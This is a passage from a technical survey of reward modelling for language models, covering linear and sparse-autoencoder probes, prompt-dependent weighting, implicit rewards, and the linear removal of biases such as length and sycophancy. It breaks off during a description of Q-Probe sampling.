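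A gap of two or three points on noisy labels could therefore reflect a considerably larger gap in how well the probes identify the better reply. But the formula may exaggerate this larger gap, because raters make most of their mistakes when two replies are about equally good, and a probe is likely to be unsure about the same pairs. Suppose half the pairs are near-ties with random labels and the other labels are all correct, so that 75% of labels are right. A probe with a measured accuracy of 62.5% is then 75% accurate on the clear pairs, and the labels can't be used to measure its accuracy on the near-ties.

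Independence also fails if raters share a bias, and some of the network's 2.3-point lead could come from predicting that bias better. Simulated labels avoid this problem because the researcher knows the reward that generated them. But that reward is usually another model's output, so a successful probe has learned to imitate that model.

Linear probes can score higher on HH-RLHF than Kirin's 61.5%. Pukdee and colleagues trained one that reached 74.0%, with a larger backbone and test labels from a reward model. This 12.5-point difference is several times the gap between linear and nonlinear probes on Ouro, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say how much of it comes from the backbone and how much from cleaner labels.

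## Designs between the two: nonlinear features with a linear reward

A researcher who needs more than a weighted sum of raw activations can still keep the weighted sum. The idea is to turn the activations into a list of nonlinear features z₁, …, z_M first, and then score a reply as

r = w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M

If each feature has a name that people understand, the score comes with an explanation, because wᵢzᵢ is the amount that feature i added or subtracted.

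Sparse autoencoders are the usual source of such features. The encoder computes z = ReLU(Wh + b), and the decoder reconstructs h as a weighted sum of directions, z₁d₁ + … + z_M d_M, plus a constant. The autoencoder is trained without preference labels to reconstruct h accurately while keeping most entries of z at zero. A common variant, TopK, keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero.

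### Two thresholded features

Return to the earlier example of truth and confidence. Suppose the activations are just truth t and confidence c, and an encoder computes

z₁ = ReLU(2t + c − 1) and z₂ = ReLU(c − t)

With weights of 1 and −2, the reward matches the values of all four replies.

| Reply | z₁ | z₂ | Contribution of z₁ | Contribution of z₂ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and confident | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
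| True and hesitant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False and hesitant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False and confident | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

We could name z₁ "true, especially if confident" and z₂ "confident but false". Every score is a sum of two interpretable terms, even though the reward is not linear in the activations. Confidence raises the score of a true reply by 1 and lowers the score of a false one by 2.

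This is the same formula as a probe with one hidden layer, whose score also splits into one term per hidden unit. A hidden-layer probe learns W from preference labels, and its units often have no clear meaning, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns W from unlabelled text. If the backbone is frozen too, only w is left to fit, so the loss is convex and the statistical theory of linear probes applies with M in place of the activation width. If M is 16 times the width, the bound requires 16 times as many pairs, unless only a few features matter. However, the autoencoder's training does not ensure that "confident but false" will be one of its features.

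Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to explain a linear reward without changing it. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) replaces h in r = w·h with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which gives each feature the weight w·dᵢ. *IR³* (2026) turns the same sum into a "scorecard" for auditing rewards, and penalises the autoencoder for errors along w. The explanation is only as accurate as the reconstruction.

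### Nonlinear features with a linear head

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model of the kind in the example, called SARM.

1. They train a TopK autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using 50 million sequences of web text. They use only the last token of each sentence, to capture what the sentence means rather than individual words.
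2. They discard the layers above the middle one, freeze the encoder and attach a linear head to its output. The eight-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active for any reply.
3. They train the head and the remaining layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. They run the trained model on another dataset, collect the texts that activate each feature and ask GPT-4o to describe what the texts have in common.

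For example, feature 58353, labeled "calculations and programming", has a weight of +0.0008, and feature 17289, labeled "harmful actions and advice", has a weight of −0.0009.

On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the 4.3-billion-parameter SARM scored 73.6, while Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model with 7.5 billion parameters, scored 71.8. Most of the lead comes from one of the six categories, in which prompts have several equally correct answers. Without that category, the averages are 72.4 and 71.7. SARM did worse on safety (91.3 against 94.2) and factuality (68.5 against 69.7). When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised linear layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. This suggests that the pretrained features help, although a model of the same depth with an ordinary linear head would have been a more direct comparison.

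These scores don't show that preferences are linear in the autoencoder's features, because SARM also trains the layers below the encoder.

Using fewer active features shortens explanations with little loss of accuracy. The extended version, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), tested 48 to 240 active features on a three-billion-parameter model, and the score stayed between 62.0 and 62.9. The choice of layer mattered far more, with scores of 36.2 at layer 7, 62.5 at layer 14 and 64.2 at layer 21.

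### Linear features with a nonlinear head

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a sparse autoencoder but puts the nonlinearity in the head. It keeps the backbone frozen, compares how often each feature is active in chosen and rejected replies, and selects the 128 features most typical of each. It then takes the inner product of the backbone's activations with each of the 256 selected decoder directions, without using the encoder. A network with 512 hidden units turns these 256 numbers into a reward.

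If SparseRM had a linear head, it would be an ordinary linear probe whose weights must combine 256 directions. It uses a network instead, so the score doesn't split into one contribution per input, though a reader can still inspect the inputs.

The head has about 130,000 trainable parameters, while the fine-tuned reward models in the comparison have between 39 and 108 million. With 1,000 training pairs per dataset and Gemma-2-9B as the backbone, SparseRM was the most accurate on questions about truthfulness and beat most of the others on two safety datasets. Liu and colleagues also gave the same kind of head different inputs.

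| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder outputs of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Selected decoder directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| All activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The selected directions beat random ones by 1.4 to 2.9 points, but using all the activations works at least as well. The encoder outputs, which SARM's head takes as input, do no better than random directions overall. Liu and colleagues explain that only a few of the selected features are active for any given reply, so thresholding discards much of the information. SARM may avoid this loss by using all its features and training the layers beneath them.

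The ranking changed when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter training data for a language model. Filtering with the selected directions led to scores of 79.9, 60.4 and 65.2 on the three tasks, compared with 78.7, 59.5 and 64.9 for all activations and 78.7, 59.3 and 62.5 for an ordinary fine-tuned reward model. Liu and colleagues think the selected directions are more stable when the replies come from a model instead of the original dataset. The advantage over all activations is at most 1.2 points, so this is weak evidence.

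### Describing a preference dataset

Sparse features can also show what a reward model would learn from a preference dataset. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, studied seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They computed a text embedding of each reply in a pair, subtracted one embedding from the other and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder had only 32 features, with four active per pair on average. A language model named each feature, and a second one checked the name by judging which reply in each of 300 new pairs showed more of the named property. The researchers dropped features whose names failed this check, then used logistic regression to estimate each remaining feature's effect on people's choices, controlling for length.

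A weighted sum of the sparse features predicted choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, while a fine-tuned black-box reward model with three billion parameters reached 0.766. Since guessing gives 0.5, the features achieve about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. They achieve 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings, which implies an AUROC of about 0.70 for the embeddings. So most of the gap between the features and the reward model comes from using fixed embeddings, and about a third comes from reducing those embeddings to a few named features.

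Preferences vary widely between datasets. On LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowers a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers a reply's chance by 14 points. In another dataset, some raters had written down their reasons. Of these reasons, 60% matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

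This predictor applies a threshold to the difference between two replies, so it is not a reward probe. It is close to the additive difference model and could produce cyclic preferences.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM keeps the features linear and makes their weights depend on the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, started from an existing eight-billion-parameter reward model and froze it. They fitted 19 linear probes on its activations, each predicting ratings for one objective, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. Most objectives were correlated with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one to bring the correlation to zero. A second network, the gate, reads the activations for the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that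 add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum

r(x, y) = g₁(x)r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)r₁₉(x, y)

where x is the prompt and y the reply.

For example, say the two objectives are safety and helpfulness. For a question about how to handle a dangerous chemical, the gate gives safety a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2. For a request for help with algebra, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose for simplicity that a cautious reply and a detailed reply each keep the same objective scores across the two prompts.

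| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward, chemical prompt | Reward, algebra prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Detailed | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The cautious reply scores higher after the chemical prompt, and the detailed reply scores higher after the algebra prompt. A fixed weighted sum of the two objectives would rank the replies the same way after both prompts.

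For any single prompt, the gate's weights are constant and ArmoRM reduces to a linear probe, so it can't express an interaction between two properties of the reply, such as truth and confidence, unless one of the objectives already captures it. The gate is also much harder to interpret than the objectives. It has about 6.3 million learned parameters, compared with 78,000 for all 19 probes. A user can see that the weight on safety is 0.8, for example, but can't see why the gate produced that weight.

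ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry reward model that supplied its backbone. The largest gains were on difficult chat prompts (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4). But Wang and colleagues also used additional ratings and preference pairs, and the comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights, so we can't tell how much the gate contributed.

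### Rewards from a few examples

A hundred or so labels are too few to fit thousands of weights. In *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) instead use the labelled examples to steer the model. They take up to 130 examples and average the output of each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) at the last token, then run a search to select the most useful heads. To score a new reply, they ask the model whether the reply meets the criterion, insert the stored averages at the selected heads and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

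The inserted averages pass through the rest of the network, so the reward is a nonlinear function that doesn't split into named contributions. An earlier version, *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), tested the method on RewardBench by asking the same question with and without the averages. Inserting them raised accuracy from 50.1% to 77.2% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 49.1% to 68.8% on LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Asking the models to judge replies with eight examples in the prompt gave 74.6% and 50.7%, respectively.

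Chai and colleagues also built PreferenceHack, a test that makes wrong answers more appealing, for example by making them longer or more positive in tone. Their method did better than GPT-4o but had 80 examples of each bias to learn from, so the test measures how well the method corrects a known bias rather than how well it resists a new one.

### Polynomial probes in practice

Polynomial probes are another way to add nonlinearity while keeping exact contributions. *Beyond Linear Probes* fits a linear probe, freezes it and then adds degrees 2 to 5 one at a time. Each degree adds a sum of 64 terms of the form λ(u·h)ᵏ. A user can skip the higher-degree terms when the linear part is already confident. The probes detect harmful prompts, so the results are only indirect evidence about preferences. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the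 share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Probe | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Low-rank quadratic | 88.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 84.8 |
| Hidden-layer network | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Degree-5 polynomial | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.5 |

The degree-5 polynomial scores 0.0 to 1.4 points higher than the linear probe. It also scores slightly higher than the hidden-layer network on all four models, so restricting the probe to polynomials doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

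The contributions are exact but hard to use. The quadratic part assigns each pair of coordinates i and j the amount (Wᵢⱼ + Wⱼᵢ)hᵢhⱼ. When the input was a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the quadratic probe's total score was 18.11, and the largest pairs contributed about 0.005 each. An explanation would therefore have to list thousands of pairs of unnamed coordinates. The paper suggests applying polynomials to sparse autoencoder features instead, which would give terms such as "confident" times "true".

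### Do the names predict what happens when features change?

A readable reward should let someone predict how the score will change if a reply gains or loses a named property. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using a method from *SAFER* (2025) to find the feature most associated with safe replies, then multiplying its weight in SARM's head by a constant. The rewards of safe replies to safety prompts rose, while other rewards barely changed. They conclude that the features are "causally controllable". But multiplying wᵢ by a constant a always changes the reward by (a − 1)wᵢzᵢ, whatever the feature means. The experiment shows that the feature is active mainly on safe replies, including in a dataset not used to choose it, but not that making a reply safer would activate the feature.

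Some of SARM's feature names are doubtful. The feature "ethical considerations" has a positive weight, but one of the texts that activate it most is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature partly detects polite endings, adding one would raise the reward without making the reply more ethical. Editing replies to add or remove the named property would test this, but Zhang and colleagues didn't do this. SparseRM's feature names raise similar doubts. The extended version, *SparseRM* (2025), links four of the top ten features for truthfulness to judging correctness, but one of the four is "concluding or summarizing statements".

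A feature's name can be accurate and still mislead readers about why the feature predicts preferences. Movva and colleagues found that mentioning sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 percentage points in one dataset. After reading the examples, they concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. Hostility to environmental concerns was an unlikely explanation because the raters leaned to the centre and left. A reward model trained on this data could learn to penalise mentions of sustainability everywhere, even where they are relevant.

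Experiments on language models that generate text also show that a feature's activity poorly predicts its effects. In one case from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), removing the feature most associated with the answer "Turkish" barely changed the probability of that answer. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although the edit to the activations was only a quarter as large. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that detect patterns in the input from features that influence the output, and finds that the first kind can be nearly useless for steering. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature's effect can also vary with context.

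These problems arise because later layers transform whatever the researcher changes. In SARM, only a weighted sum follows the encoder, so a change in zᵢ has exactly the effect its weight implies. The effects before the encoder are uncertain, because a change to the text can alter many features at once. Linear attributions to components inside a network are even less reliable, and Nadaf found that they did not predict causal effects in two trained reward models.

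Some interventions do have the effects that the features' names suggest. *ScopeSAE* (2026) used HH-RLHF to identify features as helpful or harmful, then changed their strength while a model was writing. Judges preferred the altered reply to the original 62.5% of the time when helpful features were amplified and 35.0% when they were suppressed. For harmful features, they preferred it 35.7% of the time after amplification and 62.9% after suppression. The other autoencoders tested did not have consistent effects in all four conditions.

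Movva and colleagues provide the best evidence that feature names can guide changes to a reward model. They found the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the feature for refusing requests was strongest and swapped the labels so that the refusal counted as the preferred reply. A reward model trained on the original data scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. One trained on the relabeled data scored 46.2%, with no significant change in its other abilities. This new model was fine-tuned in the ordinary way and never used the sparse features, so the name correctly described something in the data that other reward models learn.

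## Trained reward models: what the linear head reads

An ordinary reward model trains its backbone along with its linear head, so its accuracy doesn't show that preferences were linear in the original activations. Researchers can still study what training added to the last representation and how the head uses it.

### How training makes preference linear

Let A be the reply a person chose, B the reply they rejected, and p the model's predicted probability of that choice. Gradient descent changes w, but it also pushes on the activations, by a multiple of

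(1 − p)·w for h_A and −(1 − p)·w for h_B

In the example from the first section, where w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3), these moves with a step size of 1 raise the reward gap from 1.5 to 1.86 and p from 0.82 to 0.865, even if w stays fixed. A real backbone can't move each activation vector independently, because every weight change affects many replies. But training pushes in the same direction for every pair, so replies that people like for quite different reasons move towards the same side of the last representation.

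Nadaf used about 695 preference pairs to measure where the preference appears along w in two reward models: Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has an ordinary linear head, and ArmoRM, whose weights depend on the prompt. Projecting each layer's activations onto w gives a provisional reward gap. This gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through Skywork and 64% to 78% of the way through ArmoRM. Earlier layers may still carry the preference in other directions, since training fits w only to the last layer.

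*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) measured how much accuracy depends on changing the backbone. Yang, Ding and colleagues trained reward models built on Gemma-2B-it with 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback dataset, then tested them on new pairs from that dataset and on two other datasets.

| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
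|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned, still generating text | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned, still generating text | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

Even with a nonlinear head, the frozen backbone scored 8.3 points lower than the fine-tuned one on Unified-Feedback with 400,000 pairs. Ten times as much data did not improve its score there. The frozen activations probably limited its score, although a different nonlinear head might have done somewhat better.

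Unrestricted fine-tuning can distort features the model learned in pretraining, because the new reward head starts with random weights. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the original text-generating output layer and trained it alongside the reward head, on the same hidden states. This worked better than unrestricted fine-tuning, with the largest gain on HHH-Alignment, where the prompts and replies differ from the training data.

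The training method also affects how easily a linear probe can recover preferences. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares Llama reward models that learned from a weaker model's labels. The researchers froze the trained models and fitted the same kind of linear probe to each, using correct labels. Probes on models trained with a method called ANCHOR were more accurate than probes on models trained the standard way, by 4.12 points on the source dataset and by 4.89 and 0.92 points on two other datasets. The models started from the same family of backbones, so these differences reflect how training changed the representation.

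Training the representation and reward together may not find the best representation. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that the representation determines which disagreements between annotators appear in the pooled data. If two replies have the same activations, disagreements about them don't appear. A richer representation separates the replies and may expose conflicts, such as Condorcet cycles, that no single reward can fit. The best number of dimensions therefore depends on the dataset, and the paper proves that joint training doesn't guarantee progress towards it.

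### Hidden states and token probabilities

A language model can also supply a reward without a separate head. Direct preference optimization, a common training method, uses

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives reply y after prompt x, π_ref is the same model before training and β is a constant. Earlier studies had found that such implicit rewards rank new replies less accurately than reward models with a linear head. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause by training both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and Bradley–Terry loss.

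Their theory holds the activations fixed. For a linear head, one training step on a chosen reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ changes the reward of a new reply by

η·g·h_new·(h⁺ − h⁻)

where η is the step size and g is the probability the model gave to the wrong choice. Only the activations matter, so a new reply gains reward if its activations resemble those of the chosen reply, whatever words it uses. The implicit reward depends on the words themselves.

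Suppose a language model gives four one-word replies the probabilities in the table below, and people prefer "Yes" to "No". A training step on this pair raises the model's raw score for "Yes" by a small amount c and lowers its raw score for "No" by c. Because the probabilities must add to 1, every log-probability also shifts by −(0.4c − 0.2c) = −0.2c. For comparison, the last two columns show made-up activations for each reply and the resulting change under a linear head.

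| Reply | Probability | Change in implicit reward | Activations | Change with a linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | +0.8c | (1, 0) | +2c |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.2c | (0.9, 0.3) | +1.8c |
| No | 0.2 | −1.2c | (−1, 0) | −2c |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.2c | (−0.8, 0.2) | −1.6c |

The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" fall by exactly the same amount. They started equal because π and π_ref were identical, so they stay equal however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, with one-token replies and fixed activations, the implicit reward fits the training set perfectly but its accuracy is exactly 50% on pairs whose tokens were not in the training set. The linear head eventually ranks a new pair correctly whenever the max-margin weights do. These are the smallest weights that give every training pair a reward gap of at least 1. They are not guaranteed to rank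 new pairs well, because that depends on the activations.

With longer replies, the implicit reward can do worse than a tie, because training often lowers it for words that could replace a chosen word, such as "Sure" for "Yes". In one experiment, the chosen replies agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the linear head stayed perfect, but the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time.

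The researchers then trained six language models of one to eight billion parameters on either general chat or mathematics, updating all the weights.

| Training data | Test | Linear head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
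| Mathematics | Other mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Linear heads are therefore more robust to changes in wording but not to changes in subject. The theory doesn't predict an advantage on new subjects, but it also doesn't explain a ten-point deficit, which Razin and colleagues leave as an open question.

They also tested the idea that implicit rewards do badly because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. On a task of finding a route that visits every point of a graph once, the implicit reward recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the linear head's 98.0%, even though the same model never produced a valid route.

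The comparison doesn't test linearity, because neither kind of model has a nonlinear head. When replies are one word long, the implicit reward gap is also a weighted sum of the prompt's activations, with separate weights for each token. The linear head applies one set of weights to activations that represent the whole reply. Razin and colleagues also studied models that are prompted to judge whether a reply is good, with the probability of "Yes" used as the reward. Their main conclusions about linear heads held for these models too, so the advantage seems to come from representing the whole reply rather than from the head's exact form.

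### Six qualities in the last representation

A reward is a single number, so we can't tell from it which qualities of a reply the model has represented. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark called MRMBench to test this. It has six tasks, one each for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An easy version has two labels per task and a hard version has three. For each task, they froze a reward model and trained a linear classifier on its last representation, using 10,000 to 15,000 labelled replies.

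On the easy version, an eight-billion-parameter general preference model, which can represent cyclic preferences, had the best average, 79.6%. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 75.2%. The paper calls the LLaMA model a baseline, but it had also been trained as a reward model, so the gap doesn't measure what preference training adds to an unmodified backbone.

Some of the scores may be weak evidence about the activations. Five models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their classifiers gave nearly every reply the same label. The main results don't include a baseline that always picks the most common label. On the hard version, none of the 16 models exceeded 51.5% on correctness. Without a nonlinear probe, we can't tell whether the finer distinctions are missing from the activations or encoded nonlinearly.

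The benchmark tracks how useful a reward model is for training. The researchers trained ten reward models, using two backbones and five dataset sizes from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and used each to train the same language model. For every quality, the reward model's accuracy on the benchmark's hard version correlated above 0.8 with the language model's win rate on that quality. But more data and a larger backbone could improve both numbers independently, so this is weaker evidence that the benchmark can be used to choose between reward models of similar size and training.

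A linear classifier can also perfectly recover a quality that the reward ignores, such as verbosity when the model encodes it in a direction at right angles to w. Wang and colleagues tried to identify what a reward relies on by measuring how close the reply's activations lie to typical examples of each quality. This distance doesn't involve w, so it can't show what the reward relies on, but it may still be a good warning that a reply is unfamiliar. When they skipped training updates on replies far from all the examples, the language model's win rate in one run rose from about 57% to 62.5%, while skipping the same number of updates at random gave 54.3%.

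### Biases that one direction can remove

Changing the activations along a direction tests more directly what the reward depends on. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *One Bias After Another* to separate biases that a simple linear correction can fix from those it can't. They tested five reward models: three from Skywork's newer V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one based on DeBERTa. The correction has four steps.

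1. Collect replies that show the biased feature and matching replies that don't, such as a long and a short correct answer to the same question.
2. Take the final hidden state at the last token of each reply.
3. Subtract the average for the second group from the average for the first, and scale the difference to length 1. Call the result p.
4. When scoring a new reply, replace h with h − α(p·h)p and apply the existing reward head. With α = 1, this removes everything along p.

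For a linear head, the correction amounts to changing the weights, because

w·(h − α(p·h)p) = (w − α(w·p)p)·h

With w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3), p = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and α = 1, the new weights are about (0.37, −0.5, −0.28). The first coordinate loses more than half its weight, even if it also encodes something people value. The correction works well only if the direction that encodes the bias encodes little else.

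Length came close to meeting this condition. Fein and colleagues measured how often each model scored a correct solution to a school math problem above an incorrect one. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words and the verbose ones 477.

| Reward model | Concise: before | Concise: after | Verbose: before | Verbose: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
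| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa favoured long answers so strongly that it seemed competent on verbose solutions, but after the correction it did no better than chance. The newer models had the opposite bias, perhaps because their developers had tried to remove a preference for length. The correction reduced this bias in all four, although the change for Skywork-Llama-8B wasn't statistically significant.

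To test the effect of expressed uncertainty, the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers. This lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average before the correction and slightly raised it afterwards. The correction was less consistent at reducing position bias, a preference for answers in certain places in a list. The spread of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 on one dataset, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

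Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by at most 0.8 points after any of these corrections, but removing a direction can still discard useful information. In a related test, the researchers removed directions for stated confidence and measured the correlation between the confidence level each model preferred and its correctness. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 on Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 on Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of the component avoided this drop.

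### Biases that resist

The same treatment worked poorly for sycophancy, which here means agreement with an answer the user suggests. Even when the reward models could identify the right answer unaided, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues removed the direction that separates agreement from disagreement, and the table gives the results for AllenAI-Llama-8B. "Misled" is how often a wrong suggestion overturned a correct judgement, and "helped" is how often a right suggestion fixed a mistaken one.

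| Dataset | Misled: before | Misled: after | Helped: before | Helped: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| PlausibleQA | 26.5% | 23.2% | 70.1% | 27.5% |
| BigBench | 55.4% | 52.4% | 78.0% | 19.6% |

Helpful agreement fell in 18 of 20 cases across the five models and four datasets. To remove only harmful agreement, a correction has to depend on whether the user is right. This is an interaction between agreement and the user's correctness, like the one between confidence and truth, and a single direction can't express it unless the network already encodes the combination.

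The other resistant bias favors the style of particular language models. The researchers measured how much more probable a reply was under one language model than under a group of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but the one between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's reward and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 0.37.

As a further check, they trained a linear classifier to recognise each bias, removed its direction, and trained a second classifier. The table gives the range of AUROC (0.5 is chance) across the five models.

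| Bias | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

The sycophancy classifiers had to tell harmful agreement from helpful agreement, and most did poorly from the start. This supports the explanation that no single direction separates the two. The evidence for that explanation is weaker for style, because one direction held most of what a linear classifier could detect, much as it did for position. The paper also reports no failed attempt to correct the reward for style.

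These tests can show that one direction is enough to reduce a bias. When a linear correction fails, the bias may occupy many directions, share a direction with something useful, or depend on a nonlinear combination. Fein and colleagues didn't try a nonlinear correction, and they describe their categories as a guide to which biases a linear correction can handle, not as a claim about geometry.

Testing a reward model may not show whether a bias has been removed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) proves that removing a bias, replacing it with a correlated one and overcorrecting it can all produce identical scores on the test data. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward, because the differences may appear only on replies that a language model later learns to write.

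### Contributions and causes

Because the head is linear, it is also possible to divide a reward exactly among the parts of the backbone. Each layer has an attention component and a feed-forward component (an MLP), and each adds a vector to the hidden state. Setting aside the final normalisation and any constant, the reward is

r = w·h₀ + w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·c₆₄

where h₀ is the starting embedding and the c's are the outputs of the 64 components in a 32-layer model. The term w·cⱼ is the linear attribution of component j. Nadaf compared these attributions with a causal test called activation patching, which replaces a component's output for the preferred reply with its output for the rejected reply and measures the change in reward.

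The attribution and patching rankings of components did not agree. Their mean Spearman rank correlation was −0.256 on Skywork and −0.027 on ArmoRM. On a helpfulness pair, Skywork's three largest attributions were 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, all from the last three MLPs. Its three largest patching effects were 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09, all from the first two layers.

Indirect effects can produce this pattern. Suppose an early component adds 0.1 to the reward directly, and a later component uses its output to add 5. The early component's attribution is 0.1, but removing its output lowers the reward by 5.1. The exact sum describes only the last step of the calculation, so it omits how earlier components affect later ones.

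Nadaf also suggests that late components have little causal effect because parallel paths compensate when one changes. That can't explain the last MLP's small effect, since only the final normalisation and the head come after it. Patching it should change the reward by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two replies. The MLP may contribute a similar amount to both, or the patching may have misaligned replies of different lengths.

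Each average correlation comes from three preference pairs, one for each of three qualities. Individual values ranged from −0.445 to +0.125. These results show that attribution can be a poor guide to causes, but three pairs are too few to estimate how often it is.

In another experiment, Nadaf added increasing amounts of a concept's direction to Skywork's activations, for six concepts including agreement, verbosity and hedging. The reward changed linearly with the amount added. This may reflect the form of the head and not how the backbone represents the concepts, because a linear head produces a linear change for any vector added just before it, with a slope proportional to the cosine between that vector and w. For all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine.

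## Using the probe: best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

Held-out accuracy measures how well a probe judges a fixed set of reply pairs. When the probe is used to choose among many replies, the highest-scoring ones tend to include those it overrates. Best-of-N selection makes this choice once per prompt, while reinforcement learning repeatedly favours high-scoring replies and changes the model to write them more often.

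Best-of-N uses only the ranking of replies, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between their rewards. Dividing every reward by 100 doesn't change which reply best-of-N picks, but it gives reinforcement learning a much weaker signal unless the algorithm rescales the rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward that ranks every reply correctly is optimal for best-of-N but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

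### Reweighting a model's own samples

*Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear probe to improve a language model in three steps, without changing the model's weights.

1. Sample k replies from the model.
2. Compute the score Q = w·h for each reply.
3. Return one of the k replies at random, choosing each with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β).

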